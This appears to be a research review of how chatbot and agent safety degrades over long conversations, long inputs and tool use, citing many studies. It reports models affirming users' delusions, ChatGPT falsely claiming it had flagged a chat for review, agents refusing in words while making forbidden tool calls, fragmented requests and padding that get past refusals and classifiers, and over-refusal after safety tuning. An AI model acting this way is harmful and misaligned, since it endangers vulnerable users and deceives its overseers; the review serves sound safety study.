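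Some users are in distress or developing a delusion, rather than concealing a harmful request, and the model goes along with them. In May 2025, ChatGPT spent nearly a month encouraging Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analyzed the record of more than a million words with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). When Brooks finally asked ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI, it replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review, although it had no function for doing so.

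Adler also analyzed part of the record with classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop. According to the news article *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was special. These alarming rates don't compare early replies with late ones, so a model that agreed this readily from the first day would produce the same figures. The case is also public because it went badly, so it isn't evidence of how often such conversations go badly.

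Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) come closer to a controlled test in *DelusionEval*. They replayed conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, stopped at a user message, and had newer models write the next reply. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. That rate rose to 41.1% when the history included 350 more of the earlier messages. Each test scores a single reply, so the increase can't be due to longer conversations giving the models more chances to fail.

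But part of the rise may come from a different mix of conversations, because the longer version keeps only cases with 350 earlier messages available, while the baseline keeps them all. In a further analysis that controlled for how often the assistant had shown the same behavior earlier in the history, every 100 extra messages were still associated with about 4 points more delusion-linked behavior and about 4 points less discouragement of harm. Sycophancy and active help with harm showed no clear change.

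*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to become less safe with more conversation history, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer. The researchers sent all five models the same test prompts with no history, after 50 turns of a recorded conversation, and after all 116 turns. In the recording, a researcher plays a man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, and the chatbot encourages him. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* quotes the researchers as saying that GPT-5.2 had "effectively reversed" GPT-4o's safety profile.

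This is good evidence that decline isn't inevitable. A long history also contains more signs that the user is unwell, and a model can respond to those signs instead of continuing the story. But the test used only one conversation, which became more delusional as it got longer, so it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

Moore and colleagues' results suggest that newer models have improved, but that longer conversations still affect their behavior. On the same recorded conversations, delusion-linked behavior appeared in 50.3% of GPT-4o's replies and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 still showed more of it when the history was longer.

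In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on one scripted conversation. The user sends a message a day for 30 days and slowly becomes psychotic. Claude Haiku, Opus and Sonnet 4.5 began treating the situation as a possible clinical problem between days 3 and 6, and mostly kept doing so. GPT-5.1 Instant did not do so consistently until day 21, and it never suggested that the user step away from the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never recognized the problem, and offered more emotional support as the user deteriorated.

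Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came close to OpenAI's hotline example. Each mentioned professional help on day 3 and never again, although the user kept getting worse. Early recognition has a drawback too, and Sterna and colleagues criticize Haiku 4.5 for treating the user as a patient too soon. Each model went through the script only once, so small differences between models mean little.

OpenAI has since worked on recognizing such patterns. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a long conversation or several conversations. A few weeks later, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced that the company had trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier messages and had introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier conversations that the system gives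 the model when they are relevant to a serious risk.

| OpenAI's test | Improvement in safe responses, suicide and self-harm | Improvement in safe responses, harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't say how much of the improvement came from training and how much from the summaries. Within one conversation, the model's history normally includes the earlier messages, so training probably accounts for most of the gain. Across conversations, the model depends on the summaries for information about what happened before, and training affects how it uses them, so those gains can't be credited to training data alone.

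The percentages also lack a baseline, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. And the tests measure whether the model understands a late request in light of earlier messages, not whether it keeps up the safe behavior it showed at the start. To test the August 2025 claim, OpenAI would have to publish results for the same request made early and late in a conversation.

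## Does a long context weaken refusals even without a long conversation?

A long input can weaken refusals within a single turn, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and on what the extra text contains. Long conversations don't show whether tokens or turns are responsible, because both increase together. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, varied the two separately by adding 20 tool descriptions (about 10,000 tokens) to some of an agent's debugging sessions. Across 12 models, rule-breaking increased with the number of tokens, while the number of turns had no clear effect. The rules were standing instructions about formatting, such as never using bullet points, so the result is only indirect evidence about refusals.

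A more direct test keeps one harmful request fixed and surrounds it with padding, meaning text the task doesn't need.

### Padding an agent's task

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful jobs that an agent carries out with simulated tools. They chose the easiest version of each task, which lists the steps and names the first tool to call, so that poor planning would rarely explain a failure. They also ran harmless tasks for comparison.

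The padding ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens and consisted of random tokens, fiction, articles related to the task's topic, or descriptions of other tasks that the agent was told to ignore. It went either before the task, like a record of earlier work, or after it, like material a user adds to a request.

With 200,000 random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10%. These figures are from the paper's abstract, but Grok's rate only halved according to its results section, so the size of that fall is uncertain. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, then more often as the context approached the model's 128,000-token limit.

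GPT-4.1-nano completed the most harmful work when the padding was fiction and the least when it was other tasks. Grok 4 Fast showed no such pattern. For both models, performance fell more slowly when the padding came before the task. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest this is because the instructions are then close to the point where the agent starts working. The payment agent from the bookkeeper example is in the worse position, because it reads its instruction once, before thirty steps of tool results.

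### Lost ability can look like safety

AgentHarm's harm score measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes. The score falls if the agent refuses, but also if it calls the wrong tools by mistake.

The figures for GPT-4.1-nano allow a rough separation. The share of runs without a refusal fell from 95% to 60%, which on its own would multiply the harm score by 0.63. Its score on harmless tasks halved, from 80% to 40%. If it lost the same proportion of its ability on harmful tasks, the two effects together would leave

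$$0.63 \times 0.5 \approx 0.32$$

of the original harm score. The measured score fell to about a third. On this estimate, lost ability reduced the harm slightly more than the extra refusals did. Some of the refusals may not reflect safety training either, because Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something else triggered them.

Grok 4 Fast refused far less at 200,000 tokens, but by then its score on harmless tasks had dropped to zero, so it could hardly complete the harmful ones either. If a successor could still complete tasks at that length and its refusals fell in the same way, its harm score would be higher.

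The timing of a refusal also matters, because an agent that searches for a victim's details before declining has already done part of the harmful task. Some refusals came only after the agent had made at least one tool call, and the share of these late refusals grew with context length, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

The study's exact rates are hard to generalize. It tested only four models, through services that may have added their own safety filters, and its main comparison used random tokens, which few real inputs resemble.

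### Harmful aims that the model has to work out

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, 2026) varied the length of the context separately from how much the model had to infer. They hid each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set, in the text of old books. In the control condition, the request appeared word for word. In the other three conditions, a model had split it into two, three or four fragments, none of which stated the whole aim. The final message was always the same neutral instruction to describe the complete procedure based on the inserted facts.

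In the bookkeeper's 250-page file, the equivalent would be one email that mentions the approval limit, another that says the owner is away, and a third that lists the amounts.

Fu and colleagues tested 15 models with no book text, with 16,000 tokens of it, and with 64,000 tokens. They counted a reply as unsafe only if it completely fulfilled the harmful request, so partial help counted as safe. The fragment columns below show averages across the three ways of splitting a request.

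| Share of safe replies | Whole request, no padding | Whole request, 64,000 tokens | Fragments, no padding | Fragments, 16,000 tokens | Fragments, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 100% | 95% | 56% | 43% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100% | 98% | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 5% | 6% |
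| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 100% | 44% | 64% | 60% |

Splitting the request lowered the average by 44 points before any padding was added. Adding 64,000 tokens of book text lowered it by another 14 points, and nearly all of that drop had occurred by 16,000 tokens. For requests stated in full, length made little difference, and Gemini 3 Flash alone accounted for more than half of the small average decline.

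Individual models varied widely around these averages. GPT-oss-120b's safety score on fragmented requests fell by about 50 points as the text got longer, whereas Qwen3-Next-80B became safer. The effect also depended on how much the model reasoned before answering. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b gave safe replies to 12% of fragmented requests at its low reasoning setting and 63% at its high one.

Lost ability doesn't explain the failures here. Fu and colleagues also split up harmless requests, and the three models they checked reconstructed 95% to 100% of them. But lost ability may have raised the safety score in the control condition, at least for GPT-oss-20b. At 64,000 tokens, that model correctly answered only 75% of harmless requests stated in full. It replied safely to 99% of the harmful ones, but some of those replies may have been safe because the model failed to find or follow the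 request.

An older test also suggests that content matters. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,543 risky instructions with documents averaging 5,424 words. All 16 models scored lower than they did on the instructions alone. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, since a long case counted as safe only if the model answered safely both with the instruction before the document and with it after. Claude 3.5 Haiku was safe on 89.9% of the short instructions. Two independent answers at that rate would both be safe 81% of the time, close to the 77.7% it scored on the long cases. The same calculation predicts 55% for Llama-3.1-8B, but it scored 13.4%, so the scoring alone doesn't explain its decline.

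Lu and colleagues then held length constant and changed the document. The four models they examined were least safe when the document was relevant to the instruction, and random words reduced safety about as much as unrelated articles did. GPT-4o's safety fell sharply with the first 500 words of relevant text and then barely changed. The two Llama 3.1 models kept getting less safe as the text grew.

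Developers have since released successors to nearly all of the models in these three studies, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, so the exact rates are out of date. Models that reason more before answering may well do better, judging by GPT-oss-120b.

### Diluted attention

Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier tokens when it writes the next one. The weights in each attention head (one of many units that compute them in parallel) add up to 1, so every added token competes for a share. If a harmful passage has $n$ tokens with an attention score of $a$ each, and the rest of the input has $N$ tokens with a score of $b$, the passage receives

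$$\frac{n e^{a}}{n e^{a} + N e^{b}}$$

of the attention. Take a 50-token passage whose tokens each attract 20 times as much weight as an ordinary token. It gets half of the attention in a text with 1,000 other tokens, but only 1% with 100,000.

The most detailed measurements come from tests of safety classifiers such as Llama Guard. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed unsafe passages in Wikipedia text and lengthened the text from 256 words to about 32,000. The share of unsafe passages that the classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25%. When the researchers filled the space with copies of the unsafe passage instead, the share fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from dilution by the surrounding text. The comparison is imperfect, because *Overflip* (2026) found that repeating text can itself change a classifier's label.

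In the six classifiers that Chen and colleagues examined internally, attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five. Increasing attention in the heads that focused most on such passages raised detection by up to 6.4 points, while increasing it in random heads didn't help. This is evidence that attention plays a causal role, though the gain is small compared with a loss of about 50 points.

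There is less evidence for chat models. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that one model gave relatively less attention to a harmful request as the harmless reasoning before its answer got longer. But diluted attention alone doesn't fit the results of Fu and colleagues' control condition, where most models still refused a single harmful sentence in 64,000 tokens of book text. However, the final instruction in that condition, unlike a user's request for a summary, told the model to look for inserted facts, which probably drew attention to the sentence.

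Gamage's results don't fit simple dilution either. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, yet it included a required incident number every time. Simple dilution should have reduced compliance with both the ban and the requirement. In the two models that Gamage tested with neutral padding of similar length, the meaning of the added tool descriptions explained 62% to 100% of their effect, which leaves at most 38% for length itself. Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule at any length.

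In agents, a rule can also disappear from the input. *Governance Decay* (2026) shows that when software summarizes an agent's history to save space, the summary can leave out the safety rules, so the model can't attend to them at all.

### Long-context safety data is scarce

Models may also fail on long inputs because their safety training contains so few of them, and published recipes fit this explanation. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) builds long fine-tuning examples from questions and answers about documents, and covers safety separately. *From 128K to 4M* (2025), a recipe for context windows of up to 4 million tokens, leaves safety alignment to future work. *Modular Techniques for Synthetic Long-Context Data Generation in Language Model Training* (2025) offers four kinds of generated long data, none of them specific to safety. Long safety examples are often missing from these recipes, but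 only a training experiment can show whether adding them helps.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LongSafety*, ran one. (Their training set shares its name with the test by Lu and colleagues.) It has about 17,000 examples with an average length of 40,900 tokens, each pairing a long input with a safe reply. Three pipelines produced them:

- For a harmful question with harmless context, the pipeline either retrieved documents or dialogues to go with an existing question, or had a model write a misleading question about an existing text.
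- For a partly harmful context, it inserted harmful material into a longer text and built a question and answer around it.
- For a fully harmful context, it joined many harmful dialogues together or retrieved harmful documents such as crime fiction.

Most of the tasks are of the first kind, because fully harmful long texts were hard to obtain.

Training on this set raised the long-context safety scores of all six models tested, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, by 3 to 15 points. Scores also improved, though sometimes only barely, at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, beyond the training limit of 32,000.

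As a control, Huang and colleagues included a data set with the same questions and replies but without the long text. Every data set in this comparison also contained general long-context training data.

| Safety training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails, another short safety set | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| LongSafety without the long text | 50.4% | 59.1% |
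| LongSafety in full | 54.5% | 63.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that short safety data plus ordinary long data can't replace long safety data, but the table supports a weaker claim. The short version achieved more than 60% of the gain in both models, so most of the benefit came from the choice of questions and replies. The long text added four or five points, which is only about twice the sampling error on a test of 1,000 questions.

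The test was also multiple-choice, so it measured whether a model picks a safe answer, not whether it writes one. It didn't measure over-refusal, which can rise steeply after safety training. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and found that they refused 41% and 36% of harmless requests, up from 1.6% before the tuning. Both versions refused every harmful request stated in full, but gave unsafe replies to 18% and 45% of the fragmented ones.

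Producing more long safety data raises a filtering problem, because the classifiers that pipelines use to screen examples also fail at these lengths. In Chen and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 4 caught 55% of the unsafe passages at 256 words and 7% at 32,000. Checking a text in small chunks recovers much of the loss, but it can't catch a harmful aim that no single chunk states. A pipeline can avoid the problem if it hid the harmful material in the text to begin with, because the request that the material adds up to is already on record. Fu and colleagues' judge model, for instance, was given the original request and the reply, and could decide whether the reply fulfilled the request without reading the books.

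## Does a refusal learned in chat hold when the model has tools?

Models that refuse a harmful request in chat often carry it out when they have tools, though how often depends heavily on the model and the system prompt. Measurements of this gap between chat and tool use may exaggerate it, because a model without tools has to turn down a request to wire money whether or not the request is harmful.

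In the tests below, the user asks for something harmful or against the rules, unlike in Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests, where the model may take harmful actions without being asked.

### Early tests with browser agents

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 comparison of how models responded to 100 harmful tasks as browser agents and to chat versions of the same tasks. In one pair, the chat user asks for an email that persuades someone to reveal their social security number, and the browser user asks the agent to write that email to a particular address. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent, while a browser agent built on Claude 3 Opus attempted 11%.

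Tools alone didn't explain the difference, because models given dummy tools without the browser setup refused about as reliably as in chat. Putting a web page of 25,000 tokens before the chat request also made little difference, except for Gemini 1.5. Kumar and colleagues suspect that developers did some safety training with tools in the input, but not with everything else an agent's input contains.

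*SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that gives agents 250 harmful tasks on four websites, including a forum and an online shop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 64.0% of them, GPT-4o 31.4% and Qwen-2-VL-72B 0.7%. Most of Claude's refusals came after it had started the task. A human tester then took 49 tasks that Claude had refused and got it to do all of them by giving it the steps one at a time.

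Tur and colleagues conclude that safety training transfers poorly to web tasks, but their benchmark has no chat versions of those tasks, so it can't show that the models would have refused them in chat. GPT-4o's rate of completing harmful tasks is also uncertain, since the paper gives 34.7% in the abstract and 22.8% in the conclusion.

### Requests refused in chat but carried out with tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger matched test, run in October 2026, with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three forms: a chat message without tools, an ordinary prompt with tools, and a prompt that put pressure on the model, also with tools. Half of the requests were harmful, so each model received 384 harmful requests in all three forms. The tools included one for wire transfers and one for patient records. A program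 marked a tool call as unsafe if the call broke any of 20 rules, for example by requesting protected data or leaving an approval field empty.

Their main measure is conditioned divergence, the share of requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call when tools are present:

$$D = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

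Requests that the model accepted in chat don't count, so a model can't get a bad score just by refusing rarely.

Qwen3-14B had the highest divergence. It refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat (75.3%). With tools and an ordinary prompt, it made an unsafe tool call on 150 of those 289 (51.9%). Under pressure, the rate rose to 65.7%.

We can also use the published rates to calculate how often Qwen3-14B made unsafe calls on requests it did not refuse in chat. It made unsafe calls on 209 requests in total, so 59 of them came from the 95 requests it did not refuse, a rate of 62%. A refusal in chat therefore lowered the chance of an unsafe call only from 62% to 52%. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for each model.

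| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

So a chat refusal does predict safer behavior with tools in every model, but for Qwen3-14B it predicts very little.

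These rates average over three kinds of system prompt. Adding safety reminders to the prompt reduced divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

### Models that rarely call tools

Command-R-7B has the lowest divergence, but it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. Part of its good score comes from seldom using tools at all. Suppose it used them on harmless requests as often as Llama does, and kept the same ratio between harmful and harmless requests. It would then call a tool on

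$$\frac{0.11}{0.40} \times 0.83 \approx 23\%$$

of harmful requests, about twice the measured rate.

A model can also do harm without calling a tool. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models a tool that fetches a web page and 296 harmful requests. Mistral-7B fetched a page for only 7.8% of the requests, the lowest rate of the seven. But when it didn't call the tool, it usually gave a harmful answer from memory, and its overall rate of harmful answers was 67.2%.

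### Refusing in words while making the call

The most recent of these results on leading models come from Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the GAP* (2026). In February 2026 they tested six models in six regulated domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure. Most of their harmful requests used a known jailbreak technique. They ran each request under three system prompts: a neutral one, one with added safety instructions, and one that encouraged tool use.

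The study compares what a model wrote with what it did in the same run. The models had tools in every run, although later papers describe the study as a comparison of chat with tool use. The table shows the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety instructions | Tool use encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
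| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

With the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute Claude's lead mostly to avoiding tools. I think that may be too harsh, because a model that correctly declines a harmful request also makes no call. To distinguish correct refusals from general tool avoidance, we would need Claude's call rate on harmless requests, which for Command-R-7B is 40%.

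A drop in tool calls of every kind helps explain why DeepSeek unexpectedly improved when the prompt encouraged tool use. Among runs with at least one call, the share with no forbidden calls rose only from 14% to 22%.

Written refusals were a poor guide to what some models had done. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 runs, and in 211 of these (79.3%) it had attempted a forbidden tool call. For Claude, the corresponding share was 7.2%.

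The 79.3% needs careful interpretation because the only text scored was the last message, written after all tool calls had finished. A model that fetched private records and then declined to reveal them therefore counts as contradicting itself. That is still a violation, but a milder one than leaking the records. In a third of the runs, software blocked the forbidden calls and notified the model, so a final "I cannot" in those runs may just be an accurate report.

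Other cases are harder to excuse. In the test by Gupta and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B wrote that it would not search for a privileged legal file, but issued the search in the same reply. Nawal and colleagues found that 33.6% of the tool calls models made on harmful requests came in the same message as a written refusal. In one run of *Mind the GAP*, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it had identified a jailbreak attempt and would not help bypass security. It then tried to read four production credentials, reasoning that the access controls would stop anything improper.

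OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several newer models, so these rates don't describe their current agents. The study still shows that a monitor reading only the final message can miss a forbidden tool call.

### Are the tools themselves the cause?

The matched test changed the wording of the prompts along with the format. The versions with tools mention the tools by name, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the format.

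Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave the model the same prompts and rules with and without tools. Their scenario is close to the bookkeeper's. The model handles bank transfers, with a limit of $1,000 per transaction and a ban on splitting payments to get around it. Llama-3.1-70B never broke the rules in text. With tools, it made or attempted a forbidden transfer in 63% of plain cases, and in 85% of cases that presented the transfer as an internal adjustment. In one example, the model was asked to move $2,000. It refused in text, but with tools it made two transfers of $1,000.

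Mistral-7B broke the rules in none of the plain cases but 76% of the internal adjustments. (The abstract credits both models with perfect compliance in text, but the results give Mistral-7B violation rates of up to 18%.)

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues broke the change from chat to tool use into steps in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (September 2026). They kept the wording of harmful requests from AgentHarm the same and varied the instructions around them. The results below show the share of harmful requests that each of four of the eight open models refused.

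| Model | Chat | Agent-style prompt, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Tools visible, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

Telling the models that they were agents made little difference, but making the tools visible lowered refusals in all eight, even though they were instructed to answer in prose. This conflicts with the 2024 finding that dummy tools changed little. The browser study tested mostly closed models from leading companies, which may have had more safety training with tools than these open ones.

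Different wording therefore can't explain the whole gap. I think a more serious objection is that a model without tools can't do what many of these requests ask. In one chat prompt from *Behavior Beyond Text*, the user tells the model to pull a student's academic history and send it to a personal email address. Llama-3.1-70B's entire reply was "I can't fulfill that request." Any model without the tools could truthfully say this, even if the request were harmless, yet the reply counts as a refusal. Conditioned divergence may therefore include some replies that had nothing to do with safety. The bank-transfer test has the same weakness, and some of the AgentHarm requests probably do too.

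The browser study largely avoids this problem because many of its chat versions ask for text that the model could have written. Cases where a model refuses in words but makes the tool call anyway also largely avoid it. The gap is therefore real, but its size in the matched tests is uncertain.

The rules that score the calls are also sometimes wrong. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, some rules match words such as "bypass", which can appear in a legitimate query. The rules flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests, depending on the model. At the higher rate, about 10 of Qwen3-14B's 289 refused requests would be false alarms, far too few to explain 150 unsafe calls. In *Mind the GAP*, false alarms were rare for most models but reached 14.2% for DeepSeek. Both studies also score each call separately, so they can miss harm that builds up over several calls that each look harmless.

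### What changes inside the model

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, its activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that in a range of open chat models, refusal depends on a single direction in the space of these numbers. To find it, Gupta and colleagues took the activations just before the model's reply and compared their averages for harmful and harmless chat requests:

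$$\hat{r} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}, \qquad a = \hat{r} \cdot x$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for a new prompt, and $a$ measures how strongly the prompt activates the refusal direction.

When tools were present, $a$ fell in four of the five models, all except Llama-3.1-70B. In all five, a low $a$ predicted an unsafe call. When a prompt that led to an unsafe call was paired with one that didn't, the first had the lower $a$ 76% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

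The researchers then reset $a$ to its value on the matching chat prompt and changed nothing else. If the weaker signal fully explained the unsafe calls, this should have stopped them. In Qwen3-14B, it stopped only 24% of them, with the model making no call in 15% of cases and a safe call in 9%. Of the calls that Qwen3-14B still made, 89% were unsafe. The share of unsafe calls that stopped ranged from 13% in Llama-3.1-70B to 90% in Gemma-3-27B, which almost always made no call rather than a safe one when it stopped making an unsafe call.

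The direction seems to affect whether a model calls a tool, but has little effect on what it puts in the call. Making no call is usually the right outcome for a harmful request, but strengthening the signal on every prompt also blocks useful work. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, the strength that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of calls on harmless requests.

It's also doubtful that this direction represents refusal in every model. Removing it should make a model refuse less, but Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B refused more. According to the 2024 paper, such a direction might represent harm or danger instead. Llama's results warrant extra caution because its rate of unsafe calls before any intervention varies from 29% to 61% across the paper's tables.

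Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models still recognized harm when they had tools. A direction that distinguished harmful from harmless requests in chat also worked well on prompts with tools. But at the same harm reading along that direction, the models refused less often when they had tools. The difference was largest for the third of requests with the lowest harm readings, where refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower. The models tended to refuse at almost any level of harm in chat, but with tools they mostly went ahead until the reading passed a higher threshold.

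If that explanation is right, a model might refuse the bookkeeper in chat at the first sign of harm, but make the payment when it has the tool unless the harm is blatant. But a similar pattern could arise because a model without tools can't do the jobs it is asked to do, so it has to turn down mildly harmful ones as well as severely harmful ones.

All of this internal evidence comes from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, because the researchers need access to the weights. We don't know whether it applies to the largest models. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, divergence did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had less than half the divergence of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, but a 7-billion-parameter model had the least.

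### Can chat-only training reduce harmful tool calls?

Some restraint carries over to tools. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched a web page for 21% to 44% of harmful requests, but for 93% to 99% of requests just to summarize the same page.

The researchers also trained their seven open models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tool calls, and none of its harmful requests appeared in the test. Three models then made far fewer harmful calls and still used the tool for about 95% or more of harmless requests:

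| Model | Harmful requests that led to a call, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 51% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 30% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 90% | 28% |

In the other four models, the training damaged tool use. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for example, stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, so their results don't show whether refusal transferred.

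The pilot used one training run per model, and fetching a page is less dangerous than making a payment. But it shows that training on single-turn refusals can sometimes reduce harmful tool calls, although all three successful models still made many. The pilot didn't compare these refusals with an equal number of examples containing tool calls, so it doesn't show how much more a developer would gain from the agent training sets that aim to close the gap.

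## What goes wrong when the earlier replies in a training conversation were written by another model?

A model that trains only on another model's conversations never practices continuing from its own mistakes. In use, each of its replies becomes part of the history for the next one, so one bad reply can lead to several more. In theory, the total error can grow with the square of the number of turns. But in the most thorough recent comparison, which measured task skill and not safety, models trained on prewritten data did about as well as models trained on their own attempts once the researchers had tuned the training properly.

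An off-policy history contains replies that the model in training (the student) didn't write. They may come from another model, a person, or an older version of the student. Such histories cause exposure bias because the student learns from replies written by others, often by a stronger model (the teacher), but must later continue from its own.

The idea predates chatbots and first applied to single tokens. In ordinary training, a model predicts each token from the correct text so far, but when it generates text, it must rely on its own earlier tokens. In 2015, Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which randomly replaces some correct tokens in the training input with the model's own predictions.

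Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs know the same problem from behavior cloning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded actions. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that ordinary language-model training is behavior cloning with a particular loss. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell had already shown in 2011 that the errors of behavior cloning can grow with the square of the number of steps.

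### A careful teacher never shows how to recover

Suppose a careful teacher model writes the assistant's side of the bookkeeper's conversation. At turn 3, the bookkeeper asks what happens to payments just under the approval limit. The teacher explains the rule and adds that auditors watch for split payments. The teacher's later replies then all follow sound earlier ones.

The student trains on thousands of such dialogues and copies them well, but not perfectly. In one conversation, it adds at turn 3 that a larger sum could be sent in several parts. At turn 4, the bookkeeper asks how many parts $40,000 would need. The history now contains the student's own suggestion for getting around the limit. The teacher never made such a suggestion, so the training dialogues contain no example of withdrawing one. The student may build on its suggestion, because pretraining taught it to continue a text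 consistently.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues saw something similar in ordinary tasks, where models that went wrong in a conversation usually didn't recover.

Some safety data does include conversations with bad earlier replies. In the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, many of the later comparisons follow a reply that had already disclosed something harmful. But the model that wrote those replies is several years old, and its mistakes may be quite different from a current model's.

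### How the errors can add up

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* derives a limit on how much reward a student can lose by deviating from its teacher. A conversation has $H$ turns, numbered from 0 to $H-1$, and the reward at each turn lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. The student is $\pi$, the teacher is $\pi'$, and $d_t$ is the probability distribution over histories at turn $t$. The proof uses two distances:

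$$\Delta_t = \lVert d_t^{\pi} - d_t^{\pi'} \rVert_1, \qquad \varepsilon_t = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim d_t^{\pi'}} \lVert \pi(\cdot \mid h) - \pi'(\cdot \mid h) \rVert_1$$

$\Delta_t$ measures how far the student's histories differ from the teacher's, and $\varepsilon_t$ how differently the two models reply, on average, to the teacher's histories. Both add up the differences in probability over all possibilities, so they run from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). The proof then has five steps:

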